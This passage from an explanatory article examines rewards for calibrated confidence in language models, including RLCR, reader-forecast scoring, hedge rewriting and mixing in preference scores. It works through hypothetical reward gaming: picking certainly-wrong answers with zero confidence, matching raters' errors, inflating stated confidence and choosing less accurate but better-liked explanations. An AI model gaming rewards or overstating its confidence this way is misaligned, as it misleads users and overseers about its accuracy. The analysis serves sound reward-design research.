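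Band and colleagues use the logarithmic score, but their reward doesn't encourage deliberate errors because it scores the reader's forecast on a question that the writer can't change. An empty paragraph makes that forecast worse and so lowers the reward. An RLCR model chooses the answer whose correctness determines its score, so without a reward for correctness it could score well by choosing an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting no confidence in it.

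The training questions have to resemble those that readers will face. If they cover only the main cause, training does little to reward explaining how two causes interacted. Band and colleagues also told readers to ignore what they already knew, which a shopkeeper wouldn't do. Many of the model's confidence statements were percentages, so the results are weaker evidence of how readers would interpret "possibly" or "I suspect".

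### Matching hedges to confidence

RLCR scores only the stated number, so a model can write "This is clearly the answer" and then report 60% confidence. An interface that hides the number would show only the overconfident sentence.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second language model rewrites an answer so that its wording matches the system's confidence in it. The system first estimates the chance that the answer is right, for example by sampling 20 answers and counting how many agree. It then adjusts this estimate using past results, looks up hedging phrases that convey a similar level of confidence, and gives the five closest to the second model.

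The researchers built the list of phrases by asking three language models to rate how confident a sentence sounded with each phrase in it. They kept the spread of ratings as well as the average, because readers may take the same phrase to mean different probabilities. The system tries to match both the average and the spread, but the correction based on past results changes only the average.

They tested five models on three question-answering benchmarks. Using agreement between sampled answers, the method reduced the calibration error of the wording by an average of 45 to 59%, depending on the benchmark. It worked better than asking a model to hedge on its own, and better than giving the rewriting model the target confidence without a list of phrases. The second result suggests that models are not very good at choosing words to match a number.

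Language models also judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded. The researchers checked these judgments against human ratings, but a direct test of readers' forecasts would be more convincing. The method leaves the original model's training unchanged, and a rewrite can't add a cause that the answer never mentioned. A developer could use the rewritten answers as training examples, or train the model with Band and colleagues' reward so that it learns to choose suitable words itself.

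### Explanations nobody can verify

All of these rewards require a known outcome to score against, but the shopkeeper may never learn why sales fell. A developer could train a model on simulated shops, where the causes are known, and hope that its calibration transfers to real ones. RLCR's results on unfamiliar tests suggest that it would transfer only partly.

Using raters' verdicts as the outcome would bring back the original problem, because a proper scoring rule rewards a model for stating the probability that its answer passes the check, whether or not the check is accurate. Suppose a single-cause explanation is right 60% of the time, but raters mark it right 80% of the time because it sounds convincing. If y comes from the raters, the model's expected reward is highest when it states 80%.

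Predictions are often easier to check than explanations. A model might give a 30% chance that takings will recover if the shop restores its old prices for two weeks. The shopkeeper can try this, and the developer can score the forecast. The result wouldn't settle whether the explanation is right, since takings could recover for some other reason.

Causes can also interact in ways that make a single set of percentages meaningless. Perhaps customers left over the higher prices only because the new rival gave them somewhere else to go. Those customers would have stayed if the old prices had been restored or if the rival hadn't existed. Each cause could then account for the whole loss, so neither is clearly the main one. It would be better to score separate forecasts of what would happen if each cause changed, or if both did.

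### Adding preference ratings

Calibration rewards don't measure whether an answer is relevant, clear or pleasant to read, so a developer would still want preference ratings. The simplest way to combine the two is to add a reward model's score to the RLCR reward. If that score doesn't depend on the stated confidence, stating confidence honestly still gives the highest expected reward.

If the score does depend on confidence, it will distort what the model reports. Suppose the reward model adds b × c points for a stated confidence of c. The average reward is then

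p² − (c − p)² + bc

which is highest at c = p + b/2. With b = 0.2, a model with a 60% chance of being right should claim 70%. Multiplying both correctness and the squared penalty by five would reduce the best claim to 62%. Removing the confidence statement before the reward model scores the answer, as PPO-C does, would eliminate the effect for a number stated separately. It is harder to do for hedges in prose, because deleting "may" or "probably" can change what an answer claims.

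Adding a preference score to the RLCR reward can favour a worse answer, even if the preference score ignores confidence. Suppose one explanation has a 60% chance of being right and a preference score of 0, while another has a 50% chance and a score of 0.5. Under RLCR alone, their average rewards are 0.36 and 0.25. If the developer adds the preference score with a weight of 0.1, the first explanation still has the higher reward, 0.36 to 0.30. With a weight of 0.3, the second does, 0.40 to 0.36. The model would still accurately report a 50% chance of being right, but it would choose the less accurate explanation because raters liked it more.

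Developers could also ask raters to choose only between answers that give readers the same information. In Band and colleagues' example biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, most sentences included a statement of confidence, which many readers might find tiresome. Developers could produce several versions of such an answer and keep those that lead readers to similar forecasts. Raters could then choose between "There's a 70% chance that the roadworks caused most of it" and "The roadworks probably caused most of it" without rewarding overconfidence.
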